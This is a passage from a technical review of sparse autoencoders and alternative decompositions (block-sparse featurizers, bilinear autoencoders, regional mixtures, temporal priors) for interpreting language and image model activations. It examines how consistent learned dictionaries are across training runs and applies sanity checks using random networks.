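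Agreement between seeds fell when the SAEs had more latents or could use more of them at once, and rose with longer training. But longer training doesn't remove the problem. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 with up to 10 billion tokens, the share of atoms that almost never reappeared in other runs levelled off at about 8%. SAEs with the sum penalty were more stable but explained only 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK SAEs at a similar sparsity.

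The unstable atoms also contributed less. Gerasimov and colleagues compared removing stable atoms with removing four times as many unstable ones, since unstable atoms were active less often. Removing the stable atoms still damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more. They then trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few of these atoms were stable, although automatic explanations of them could still score highly. Agreement between seeds can therefore distinguish a trained network from an untrained one in a case where explanation scores can't.

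Good reconstruction is weak evidence that two SAEs agree. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. On Gemma-2-2B, an SAE trained on 5 million tokens preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the reference, but only 2% of its latents had a strict match in the reference. For an SAE trained on 50 million tokens, the share was 29%.

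Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic, reporting an average cosine of 0.80 between matched atoms for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M. This conflicts with the 42% less than it seems to, because their SAEs had half as many latents, they chose the training settings that gave the most agreement, and an average of 0.80 can include many poor matches. About 17% of the pairs had a cosine below 0.58. The average was 0.51 for the rarest latents and 0.96 for the most frequent.

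Two dictionaries can also disagree even when both have found the right concepts. Song and colleagues created artificial data with 80 concepts and trained SAEs with 160 latents. The best-matching atoms had an average cosine of 0.95 with the true directions, but the dictionaries had an average cosine of only 0.77 with each other. With twice as many latents as concepts, several atoms could fit the same concept, and different runs learned different ones.

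### Same atoms, different latents

Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data converge to the same atoms if, among other conditions, training finds the best solution and that solution is unique. Either condition could fail. Nelson and colleagues study uniqueness. They call an SAE nearly identifiable if independent runs on unlimited data give nearly the same atoms and nearly the same latents for each input, apart from order and sign.

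Matching atoms don't guarantee matching latents. Take the earlier dictionary with atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and allow two active latents. The vector (3, 5) then has two exact descriptions:

$$(3, 5) = 3\,(1, 0) + 5\,(0, 1) = 1\,(0, 1) + 5\,(0.6, 0.8).$$

Two SAEs could share this dictionary and rebuild the vector perfectly, yet one could activate the latent for the first concept and the other the latent for the third. Nelson and colleagues prove that, for some dictionaries, every encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different latents on some inputs.

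The two lists of latents in the example differ by (3, 4, −5), and the atoms weighted by these numbers sum to zero. With $k$ active latents, this ambiguity can't arise if no set of $2k$ atoms cancels this way.

Song and colleagues combine this condition with an older theorem. Given enough varied examples, any two such dictionaries that reconstruct every example exactly with $k$ active latents must be the same, up to the order and scaling of their atoms. But the theorem uses $k\binom{m}{k}^2$ examples for $m$ atoms, which is 940,800 for only 16 atoms and three active latents.

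Real SAEs don't rebuild activations exactly, so they need the stronger restricted isometry condition, under which every sparse list roughly keeps its length. Nobody can check this for a large dictionary. With 4,096 atoms and 40 active latents, there are about $10^{170}$ sets of 80 atoms to examine. Nelson and colleagues therefore require it only for combinations that occur in the data. They take the latents active on either of two inputs, call this set $S$, and ask whether the atoms in $S$ are close to perpendicular. For atoms $d_i$ of length 1, their measure equals

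$$R(S) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{i \ne j \,\in\, S} (d_i \cdot d_j)^2.$$

They prove that if two SAEs satisfy this approximate condition and concepts occur in sufficiently varied combinations, the differences between the two SAEs' atoms and between their latents shrink to zero as the reconstruction error does.

Their design, the identifiable SAE or iSAE, makes two changes to TopK. It uses AbsTopK, so that one atom can serve two opposite directions, and it adds $R(S)$ to the loss. A second version, iSAE-ME, also replaces the one-step encoder with five steps of

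$$z^{(t)} = \mathrm{AbsTopK}\big(V z^{(t-1)} + W(x - b)\big), \qquad z^{(0)} = 0,$$

where $V$ is another learned matrix. If $W = D^\top$ and $V = I - D^\top D$, each step takes the dot products of the atoms with whatever part of $x - b$ the current latents haven't rebuilt, and adds them to the latents. The encoder can then correct the double counting that overlapping atoms cause.

The table compares pairs of SAEs trained with different seeds. "Atoms" is the average absolute cosine after matching. "Latents" is the number active in both SAEs divided by the number active in at least one.

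| Design | Artificial data: atoms | Artificial data: latents | Pythia-160M: atoms | Pythia-160M: latents | Pythia-160M: squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.166 |
| AbsTopK | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.177 |
| iSAE | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.179 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.148 |

With 40 active latents, a score of 0.40 means two TopK SAEs share about 23 of them on a typical input. For AbsTopK, the number is about 31.

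Every change helps on the artificial data, which consists of sparse sums. On Pythia, allowing negative latents accounts for the whole improvement. Adding the penalty makes atoms that occur together more nearly perpendicular, but the SAEs agree less than with AbsTopK alone. The five-step encoder has the lowest error and the worst agreement. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to optimisation, with training stopping at different imperfect solutions. They may be right, but the same results could arise if Pythia's activations aren't sparse sums. We can't use the theorem to tell which explanation is correct, because its guarantee covers errors close to zero.

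### Replacing the one-step encoder

The encoder affects the atoms as well as the latents, because training adjusts each atom according to how active its latent is. If the encoder gets the latents wrong, the atoms move in the wrong directions. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) suspect this is an important source of disagreement between runs.

To measure the encoder's errors, they trained SAEs on artificial data, froze the dictionaries, and then searched for the best sparse list for each input separately. One ReLU SAE with 3,072 atoms had found nearly the right directions, with an average cosine of 0.98. Replacing its encoder with the search raised the correlation between the latents and the true amounts from 0.83 to 0.98, and the explained variance from 66% to 89%. In a TopK SAE with 9,216 atoms, the directions were far from the true ones, with an average cosine of 0.23. The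 search couldn't compensate for that, and the correlation stayed at 0.05.

Their method, ConSDL, therefore uses the search throughout training. For each input, it finds the latent values that minimise the reconstruction error plus a penalty on their sum. It then keeps the same latents active and recalculates their values without the penalty, which makes them too small. Finally, it holds the latent values fixed and updates the atoms, with an extra penalty on very similar atoms that are active together.

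ConSDL recovered the atoms and latents almost perfectly in all 16 artificial settings. On activations from GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and two image models, the average cosine between seeds was 0.84 for atoms, and the average correlation between matched latents was 0.78. ConSDL beat the best of six other designs on each measure, by 1.9% for atoms and 13.3% for latents, so the search mainly makes the latents more consistent.

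The search alone doesn't achieve this. Without the other two steps, 9,767 of the 12,288 atoms for Pythia were never active, and the average cosine was 0.29. Recalculating the latents as well raised the average cosine to 0.84, above the full method's 0.81, but the dictionary then contained 3,191 near-duplicates, which can account for part of a high agreement score.

Choi and colleagues tested only models with 768 dimensions, and searching is slower than using an encoder. Dictionaries trained with different seeds still disagreed more on real activations than on artificial ones, so the one-step encoder can't fully explain the disagreement. Choi and colleagues suggest that real activations may involve more concepts, more uneven frequencies, or curved shapes that no sparse sum fits exactly.

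### The case for atomic features

Peng and colleagues think the disagreements are compatible with a single correct dictionary. They assume that the representation of any text is exactly a sparse sum of $M$ true atoms. The atoms have length 1, their amounts are never negative, and at most $K$ amounts are nonzero for any text. They also assume the lower half of the restricted isometry condition, which requires that $\lVert Av \rVert \ge \gamma \lVert v \rVert$ for every list $v$ with at most $2K$ nonzero entries, where $A$ is the matrix of atoms and $\gamma$ is a positive constant.

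Their first theorem is that the true dictionary is the only efficient one if the texts are rich enough, meaning that every set of $K$ atoms occurs together in amounts that vary freely. Then no other dictionary of this kind can describe every text exactly with fewer than $K$ active latents, and one with the same size and the same $K$ must be identical to the true dictionary up to order. A smaller dictionary needs at least $2K$ active latents for some texts.

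Earlier uniqueness theorems fixed the size of the dictionary, whereas this one compares dictionaries of different sizes. In practice, though, nobody knows $M$, and an SAE probably has far fewer latents than there are concepts. The second theorem, the recovery principle, covers this case. Let $p_i$ be the frequency of atom $i$, and let $T(m)$ be the total frequency of all atoms except the $m$ most common. A dictionary of size $m$ recovers atom $i$ approximately if

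$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

for a constant $C$ that doesn't depend on $m$ or $M$. The dictionary must use the right $K$ and have a loss within a constant factor of the best possible. The data must also separate the atoms, so that no atom always comes with another. Larger dictionaries should then keep the common atoms and add rarer ones.

The theorem's guarantee is weak. If the frequencies fall as $i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha > 1$, it covers a number of atoms proportional to $m^{1 - 1/\alpha}$. For $\alpha = 2$, a dictionary 32 times larger is guaranteed fewer than six times as many atoms. If $\alpha$ is below 1, the rare atoms together outweigh even the most common one until the dictionary contains nearly all of them, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing before then. The latent frequencies that Michaud and colleagues measured in Gemma Scope fell this slowly. In simulations, Peng and colleagues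 recovered many more atoms than the theorem guarantees.

A third theorem covers hierarchies, in which a specific concept implies a general one. If their amounts are $z_{\text{child}}$ and $z_{\text{parent}}$, absorption changes the parent's latent to

$$z_{\text{parent}} - \delta\, z_{\text{child}}.$$

Here $\delta$ is again the share of the parent that the child's atom carries. Peng and colleagues assume that the child's amount can be much larger than the parent's, so any positive $\delta$ would sometimes make the latent negative, which isn't allowed. The theorem therefore rules out absorption only if the strengths of general and specific concepts vary in this way.

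### Testing the three predictions

The theory predicts that many atoms in small dictionaries will reappear in all larger ones, that dictionaries trained on different texts will share the atoms common in both sets of texts, and that large enough dictionaries will have latents for both general and specific concepts. Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into one vector, mainly for search and comparison. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on vectors from 90 million texts.

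In the dictionaries with 4,096 atoms, 72.6% of the directions for the Gemini model and 69.4% for the Nemotron model had a match in every larger dictionary, where a match again meant a cosine of at least 0.7. Matching latents by when they were active, with a correlation of at least 0.7, gave 59.7% and 66.4%. Latents that were active more often were more likely to persist.

To test the second prediction, they trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five collections of text. Between 26% and 59% of the SAE directions matched across pairs of collections. The share for principal components was at most 15% and usually close to 1%. One of the five collections contained all the others, so some pairs overlapped. Principal components are also an easy baseline to beat, because a small change in the data can rotate them when several have similar variance.

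The two models also had concepts in common. Of the 131,072 latents in each of the largest SAEs, about 11,000 (roughly 8%) matched across the models at a correlation of 0.7. These included latents for mechanical bearings, trade tariffs and comments in source code.

For the third prediction, they used labelled hierarchies of word beginnings, places and species. On average, latents matched the labels best at every level in the two largest dictionaries. Some general concepts also disappeared at medium sizes and then came back. The table gives the percentage of words on which the Gemini latent for "begins with a" was active:

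| Latents in the SAE | Allowed active | Words in "ab" | Words in "ap" | Words in "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

Peng and colleagues explain this with "molecules", their term for learned atoms that combine several true ones. Suppose the true atoms are "pet", "dog" and "cat". An SAE with only one latent for these atoms learns a mixture that is active on all pets. With two latents, it does best to learn "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no latent is active on every pet. With three, it can learn the true atoms, so one latent is again active on all pets.

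In this account the number of latents matters, but the larger SAEs in the experiment could also activate more latents at once. When the researchers gave the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest, the dip disappeared. The smaller SAEs had probably lost the general concept because they had too few active latents to represent it along with the specific one, as in absorption. This fits the theory, which requires the right $K$ at every size, but it means that a concept's disappearance and return are evidence about sparsity more than about dictionary size.

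The results on seeds seem to suggest the opposite. Gerasimov and colleagues found that raising the number of active latents from 32 to 80 lowered the share of stable atoms from 62% to 50%, and Paulo and Belrose also found less agreement with more active latents. If too few active latents were the main problem, agreement should have improved. Perhaps the right $K$ is lower for the activations in these experiments than for embeddings of whole texts. Peng and colleagues name the residual stream as a natural place to test the theory next.

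Much of the remaining evidence on seeds is compatible with the theory. Common latents agree across seeds better than rare ones, as it predicts. The share of matches falls in larger dictionaries, which is also compatible because the theory predicts a growing number of stable atoms, not a constant share. However, almost any account would predict that SAEs learn common concepts more reliably, because they train on more examples of those concepts.

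### What counts as the same atom?

A cosine of 0.7 is far too high to arise by chance in thousands of dimensions, but it still allows an angle of about 45 degrees. Suppose the true directions for "begins with a" and "ab" are perpendicular, and absorption has replaced the atom for "ab" with an equal mixture of the two. The mixture has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so it would count as a match for either.

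Similarly, in the Gemini results, a direction persisted while its latent stopped detecting the concept. The atom for "begins with a" in the SAE with 2,048 latents consists almost entirely of the final atom, with a weight of 0.92, although its latent misses about three quarters of the words in "ab". Comparing when latents are active is therefore the more informative test, and it gave somewhat lower shares.

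An atom can also pass the threshold after splitting into narrower ones. Choi and colleagues give the example of a ConSDL atom for golden retrievers in an image model. A dictionary four times larger had six related atoms, with cosines to the original between 0.65 and 0.75, that responded to details such as fur, tails and muzzles. At a threshold of 0.7, the broad atom could count as persisting.

Curved concepts are a problem for the postulate. A circle around the origin needs at least three atoms when latents can't be negative, and any three vectors in a plane have a weighted sum of zero. This linear dependence violates the isometry condition when $K$ is 2 or more. If the centre of the circle is away from the origin, three independent atoms can enclose it, but they would always be active together, and the uniqueness theorem requires every combination of atoms to occur.

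Peng and colleagues reply that curves can arise from ordinary atoms whose latents are correlated, and they show small groups of latents that trace dates and colours. The twelve months could then be twelve true atoms. We can't tell from persistence at a threshold of 0.7 whether they are, because four or more atoms spaced evenly around a circle would pass at any rotation, as they would in the test by Gerasimov and colleagues.

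## Do decompositions with other assumptions find more?

A standard SAE can't record that several of its latents belong to one concept. We can group latents after training, but the groups are unreliable when latents overlap. Several newer methods change the assumptions instead. Some replace single directions with subspaces, curved surfaces or regions, and others stop treating each token separately.

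### Blocks of atoms

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, introduce block-sparse featurizers, which divide the dictionary into $G$ blocks of $b$ atoms. They start from the additive mixture of manifolds that Bhalla and colleagues proposed and assume that each concept lies in its own small subspace. The reconstruction is $\hat x = \sum_g D_g z_g$, where the columns of $D_g$ are the atoms of block $g$ and $z_g$ is a list of $b$ coefficients, which may be negative. The ideal coefficients minimise

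$$\tfrac12 \Big\lVert x - \sum_g D_g z_g \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \cdot (\text{number of blocks with } z_g \ne 0).$$

The penalty counts active blocks, so using every coefficient in an active block doesn't increase it. The resulting code uses few blocks, with dense coefficients in each.

Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard, so the encoder first computes provisional coefficients $v_g$ with a linear map and then selects blocks by the length of $v_g$. There are three versions:

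- The vanilla version keeps the $k$ blocks with the longest $v_g$.
- The Grassmannian version selects blocks in the same way, but the atoms in each block are perpendicular and have length 1, and the encoder reuses them as its weights.
- The group lasso version sets $z_g = \max(1 - \theta/\lVert v_g \rVert,\, 0)\, v_g$. With $\theta = 1$, (3, 4) becomes (2.4, 3.2), while (0.3, 0.4) becomes (0, 0) because its length is below 1.

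A circle of radius 1 around the origin shows how a block differs from single atoms. If the block has atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1), the coefficient vector at angle $\theta$ is $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. Its length is always 1, so the encoder can select the same block at every angle.

| Dictionary | Active at each point | Worst error | Arc covered by each unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 single atoms | 1 latent | 0.38 | 45° |
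| 32 single atoms | 1 latent | 0.10 | 11° |
| 4 single atoms | At most 2 latents | 0 | 180° |
| 1 block of 2 atoms | 1 block | 0 | 360° |

We can still rotate the block's two atoms by any angle without changing the reconstruction. In a standard SAE, this would change which points each latent responds to. Here it changes only the coordinates inside the block, so the unit we want to interpret stays the same. The coordinates have no meaning of their own, and Fel and colleagues choose axes afterwards with principal component analysis.

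### Tests on shapes and images

Fel and colleagues first tested on artificial data made by summing known shapes. For each shape, they found the block that best predicted its presence and measured how much of the shape's variance that block reconstructed. The three versions scored between 0.93 and 0.97, close to the achievable 0.99, while a TopK SAE scored 0.53. The test favours the block method because the data matches its assumptions and the measure scores the SAE on a single latent. A single non-negative latent can explain at most a quarter of the variance of a centred circle, even if the other latents represent the rest perfectly.

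They compared dictionaries on activations from the image model DINOv3 by description length, which is the number of bits needed to specify the active blocks, their coefficients, the remaining error, and a share of the dictionary. Blocks of two to four atoms generally gave the shortest descriptions with the Grassmannian version. Even blocks of 16 atoms used only about three dimensions on average.

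In principle, blocks save bits because one label covers several atoms. Specifying one active block out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, while specifying two active atoms out of 2,000 takes about 21. But the published curves hold the number of blocks fixed, so the SAE in each comparison has fewer atoms and fewer active coefficients. The shorter descriptions with blocks therefore come from the smaller remaining error, not from shared labels.

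The individual blocks are more persuasive. InceptionV1, an older image model, has a well-known family of neurons that each respond to curves at certain orientations. One block was active for all orientations and represented them as a closed loop. Three waves, with one, two and three cycles per full turn, accounted for 89% of its variance. The two-cycle wave repeats every 180 degrees, which could explain why some of the neurons respond equally to opposite orientations.

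In DINOv3, another block tracked the amount of sunlight on twelve rendered objects as the researchers moved the sun. They also steered SDXL, an image generator, by moving within the block for an object such as a pretzel or a hat, which produced different versions of the object. They show example images but don't measure how well the steering works.

### The independent follow-up

Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, tested the Grassmannian version on 64 line segments and 64 curved shapes in 128 dimensions, with four present in each example. They gave it 256 blocks of three atoms, and also let the competing SAE group its latents after training:

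| Method | Independent concepts | Correlated concepts |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, single atoms | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE, best grouping | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Block-sparse featurizer | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The numbers are again shares of variance. The follow-up confirms the advantage over SAEs, but grouping removes much of it when concepts are independent. The follow-up doesn't confirm that one block reliably holds one concept, because across ten random seeds only segments, spheres, helices and tori nearly always had a good block. Other shapes had one in only some runs.

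When a concept split, it almost always split between two blocks, which covered nearly perpendicular parts of it. Neither adding blocks nor reducing them to one per concept helped. Allowing eight active blocks instead of four made every concept split. Overlap between concepts probably explains only a small part of the shortfall. If all four concepts have equal length, the other three add interference to a three-dimensional block equal to about 7% of one concept's squared length.

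Jerpelea and Ananthram reduced splitting with a new selection rule, Tournament Top-K, which goes through the blocks from strongest to weakest and skips any that overlap too much with one already accepted. On the correlated data, the share of well-recovered shapes rose from 77% to 90%. They had no success with blocks of different sizes. The three-dimensional blocks tended to be selected because they had longer coefficient lists, and correcting for size favoured the one-dimensional blocks too much.

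Fixed block sizes also cause the opposite error. Up to three straight-line concepts sometimes shared one block, which would make unrelated concepts look like parts of a single one. In the image models DINOv3 and CLIP, most concepts were split among several blocks, so the researchers had to remove quite a few blocks to see an effect.

### Blocks in language models

Dalili and Mahdavi apply a similar design, the Subspace-Aware SAE, to language models. It also selects blocks by length, but its penalty can lower the dimension of each block separately. If $E_k$ is the encoder matrix for block $k$, then $D_k E_k$ maps the activation vector to that block's contribution. The training loss includes

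$$\lambda \sum_k \lVert D_k E_k \rVert_*,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. These measure how strongly the block responds along each of its independent directions.

Suppose a block is always active, its input has variance $v$ along some direction, and it returns a share $s$ of that part of the input. The expected error plus the penalty is

$$v(1-s)^2 + \lambda s,$$

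which is lowest at $s = 1 - \lambda/(2v)$, or at zero if this is negative. A circle of radius 1 has $v = 0.5$ along both of its directions, so with $\lambda = 0.1$ the block returns 90% of each. If a third direction contains only noise with variance 0.04, the best share is zero, and the block becomes two-dimensional.

This worked only partly in practice. On artificial data, the penalty reduced the effective dimension of blocks for one-dimensional concepts from 7.1 to 4.2, still far above 1. Blocks for eight-dimensional concepts stayed at 7.9. Dalili and Mahdavi also prove that the best solution assigns a concept to a single block, but the proof covers only one concept on its own, spread evenly over a sphere, so it doesn't rule out the splitting that the follow-up found in sums of many concepts.

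They trained the method on GPT-2 Small with 4,096 blocks of six atoms and 20 active blocks, and compared it with three kinds of SAE that had the same number of atoms and 120 active latents:

| Measure | Subspace-Aware SAE | Best of the three SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction quality kept (100% = original model) | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| First-letter words fully absorbed | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Average absorption in ten concept families | 23.9% | 46.4% |
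| Identifying the member of a family | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Automatic explanation score | 83.2% | 88.4% |

The families include weekdays, countries and colours. A classifier could use one block or up to six SAE latents to identify a member, such as Tuesday. This comparison supports the main claim that a block keeps together information that an SAE spreads over many latents. The family absorption score is less comparable because it counts a whole block as one unit but counts SAE latents separately. With blocks of only two atoms, the score rose to 43.4%, nearly the level of the best SAE.

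The method loses 1.3% of prediction quality, while the best SAE loses 0.3%. A block is also harder to describe in a sentence. One GPT-2 block responds to days, months, years and seasons, each in a different region of the block. That could be one concept of time or several concepts sharing a block, and we can't tell which from the geometry alone.

In Mistral 7B, the researchers selected a block that responds to month names and removed its subspace from the activation vector. The probability that the next word was a month fell from 86.1% to 40.9%. Removing a control block for the same concept hardly changed the probability. The probability didn't fall to zero when the selected block was removed, which suggests that this block didn't contain everything the model uses to predict months.

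Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks will suit language less well than images. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (Chang and Krutsylo, 2026) also works on vision, and uses labelled objects to guide what each block learns. AI reviewers found a specific shared meaning in 93.4% of pairs of image regions from its blocks, compared with 67.9% for blocks trained with the same object losses but without the special initialisation and adaptive weighting. The advantage partly extended to objects left out of the guidance, where one selected block detected 66.1% of examples instead of 59.2%. This method requires someone to choose and label the objects, whereas dictionaries are usually meant to find concepts nobody has listed.

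### Quadratic latents

Bilinear autoencoders change how a latent responds to its input. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, replace the dot product with a quadratic expression,

$$z_i = x^\top W_i x = \sum_j c_{ij}\,(w_j \cdot x)^2,$$

where the $w_j$ are directions that all latents share and the $c_{ij}$ are fixed weights. On the unit circle, let $w_1$ = (1, 0) and $w_2$ = (0, 1). The sum of the two squares is $\cos^2\theta + \sin^2\theta = 1$ at every point, so one latent detects the whole circle. Their difference is $\cos 2\theta$, which is positive near the horizontal axis and negative near the vertical one. The boundaries of such latents can be ellipsoids or hyperboloids, which we can work out from the weights without running any text.

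Summing squared linear readouts can produce a new shape, whereas summing the readouts themselves only gives another linear readout. The bilinear autoencoder learns these combinations during training, so we don't have to group latents afterwards. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) points out that its latents don't have the sharp on–off boundary of a ReLU. Combined latents can also be negative.

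The autoencoder also reconstructs the table of products $xx^\top$ instead of $x$. For $x$ = (3, 4), the entries are 9, 12, 12 and 16, and they are the same for (−3, −4). The method therefore can't distinguish exactly opposite vectors. If male and female were represented only by $d$ and $-d$, it would miss the difference. Real activation vectors may have another component that is always positive, and its product with $d \cdot x$ would then preserve the sign of $d \cdot x$.

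Dooms and colleagues trained three versions on the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5. Allowing a few squares per latent lowered the reconstruction error compared with one square, and allowing any number lowered it further. They interpret this as evidence that many concepts have several dimensions. I find it weak evidence, since each version has more freedom than the one before and would probably fit better even without such concepts. The latents are more informative. In the version with a few squares, five dimensions were enough for most latents, and one latent placed uses of "drug" between common addictions such as coffee and smoking.

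They also argue that squared latents are naturally much more selective, but their comparison uses the same threshold for $w \cdot x$ and $(w \cdot x)^2$. For vectors of length 1, the square exceeds 0.5 only when the dot product exceeds 0.71 in absolute value, so a linear latent with a threshold of 0.71 would be about as selective.

Quadratic latents don't remove the disagreement between dictionaries. Autoencoders that differed only in their sparsity penalty had 15–50% agreement between individual latents, but more than 90% agreement between overall subspaces when the penalties were similar. Gerasimov and colleagues found a similar pattern of unstable atoms and stable subspaces in GPT-2. Dooms and colleagues haven't yet tested whether changing a quadratic latent changes the model's output as the latent's shape predicts.

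### Local regions

All the block methods assume that an activation vector is a sum of concepts. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, assume instead that it comes from one of many regions. Their method, a mixture of factor analysers, describes a vector in region $k$ as

$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \varepsilon.$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the region's centre, $W_k$ contains ten directions along which its vectors vary, $z$ gives the position along them, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The method calculates the probability that $x$ came from each region, then averages the regions' reconstructions, weighted by these probabilities.

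They trained mixtures of 1,000 to 32,000 regions on 100 million activation vectors from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Some regions covered a single word, such as "National", with directions for sports leagues or government bodies. Others covered a theme, such as film genres. Larger themes spanned several regions. Emotions, for example, had neighbouring regions for happiness, surprise and so on. This is another form of tiling, although each tile has its own dimensions.

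The regions performed well in causal tests. One benchmark swaps part of the activation vector to change a single fact about a place, such as its continent, without affecting the others. After a supervised step that selects the relevant components, regions scored 85.7% on continents in Gemma, compared with 71.7% for SAE latents. Using only the regions' centres worked equally well for such facts. But on a task that tracks the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, leaving out the local directions reduced the score from 80% to 39%.

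Shafran and colleagues also steered by moving activation vectors part of the way towards a region's centre. They scored the resulting text on a combination of fluency and how well it matched the intended concept. In Gemma, the median score was roughly double that of steering with SAE latents, but prompting the model worked better still.

They report that 96% of a region-based reconstruction was interpretable, compared with 29% for SAEs. That difference is hard to judge because people decided whether a position within a region was meaningful by looking at its neighbours, while a language model decided whether an SAE latent's existing label fitted the text.

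The method has trouble with concepts that add together. Suppose one region is centred at (1, 0) and another at (0, 1), with no local directions. If both concepts are present, the activation vector is (1, 1), but equal weights give only (0.5, 0.5), because the weights, like SpaDE's latents, must sum to 1. A separate region for each combination would solve this, but the number needed grows too quickly, as it does with SpaDE's prototypes. Local directions in a larger region can cover some combinations, but each region has only ten directions.

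In the artificial sums that Fel and colleagues used, regions recovered only 38% of each concept's variance. Adding the contributions instead of averaging them raised this to 88%, but adding them doesn't follow from the assumption that each vector belongs to one region.

### Dependence between tokens

Changing the shape of the unit still leaves each token on its own. The standard SAE loss has a separate term for each token, so we could shuffle all the activation vectors in the training data without changing the loss. Minimising it amounts to finding the most probable latents under a prior of the form

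$$p(z) \propto \prod_t \prod_i e^{-\lambda' z_{t,i}}, \qquad z_{t,i} \ge 0,$$

where $z_{t,i}$ is latent $i$ at token $t$, and $\lambda'$ depends on the sparsity penalty and the assumed noise. Because the prior is a product over tokens, it treats a concept's presence at one token as no evidence about the next. This makes training simple, since researchers can store activation vectors and use them in any order. But a text about cooking usually stays about cooking for many tokens. A latent that is active on ten tokens in a row has the same penalty as one that is active on ten scattered tokens with the same strength.

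Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) criticise this prior in *Priors in Time*. Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, divides each activation vector into a part that is predictable from earlier tokens and a remainder that contains new information. In a recipe, the topic would mostly belong to the first part and an unexpected ingredient to the second. A standard SAE isn't trained to separate them. However, the division depends on how good the predictor is, and predictable information isn't necessarily a single concept, so we would still need to explain what the predicted part contains.

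*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, by Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, keeps the usual sum of atoms but adds a term that encourages some latents to have similar values on neighbouring tokens, in order to separate lasting properties, such as topic, from properties of individual words. This should help most where an ordinary latent switches on and off during a passage about one subject. The assumption of persistence is wrong for a concept that matters at only one token, such as a sudden negation, so the design also needs latents without the added term. The atoms are still single directions, and the new term would not stop several of them from tiling the circle of months.

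## How can one tell the model's structure from the method's?

Single atoms, blocks and regions can all rebuild the same activation vectors, so a good fit doesn't show which of them describes the model. Researchers therefore use other tests, such as removing the structure that a method should detect and checking whether its scores fall. They also use data with known concepts, compare dictionaries with simpler tools, and change activation vectors to see how the output changes.

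### Dictionaries for untrained networks

Bricken and colleagues ran their check on a one-layer transformer with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, extended it to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. As a control, they ran the trained model but gave every token a new random vector each time it occurred, so the activation vectors contained no consistent information about the text.

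They then trained TopK SAEs on all versions and scored automatic explanations of the latents, as Bricken and colleagues had. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the control's scores were close to chance. The trained and random versions were also closer to each other in explained variance than either was to the control.

Part of the reason may be that random layers preserve sparse sums. If the input to a layer is $Dz$, where $z$ is a sparse list, multiplying it by any matrix $W$ gives $(WD)z$, which has different atoms but the same list. The list could record only which token is present, and a latent for a single token is easy to explain. Random layers may also add structure of their own. In a toy experiment, the outputs of a random two-layer network could be described sparsely almost as well when the inputs were pure noise as when they were sparse.

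Heap and colleagues did find one measure that separated trained models from random ones, the entropy of each latent's activation over different tokens. This entropy is 0 bits if all the activation falls on one token and 3 bits if it is spread equally over eight. It rose from layer to layer in trained models and stayed low in random ones. But it was high throughout the control, where the latents had nothing consistent to respond to. High entropy is therefore a sign of an abstract concept only if the latent also has a good explanation.

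### Random dictionaries for trained networks

We can also keep the trained model and restrict how much the dictionary can learn. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained some SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with atoms fixed at their random starting directions, and others with atoms that could move only a limited distance. The encoder could still learn.

The table shows BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents, of which 160 are active on average. Probing accuracy is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the single best latent, and guessing would score 0.50. The editing score, from the RAVEL benchmark, averages how often an edit changes the intended fact, such as the country Paris is in, and how often it leaves other facts unchanged.

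| Minimum cosine with the random start | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (ordinary SAE) | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (atoms fixed) | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Automatic explanations scored 0.90 for the ordinary SAE and 0.88 for the one with a limit of 0.80. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that one can't establish from the usual scores that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

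This is clearest for probing, where the score hardly depends on how much the atoms can learn. With tens of thousands of latents, at least one will probably correlate with almost any label. Freezing a random encoder instead of random atoms still gave a probing score of 0.64.

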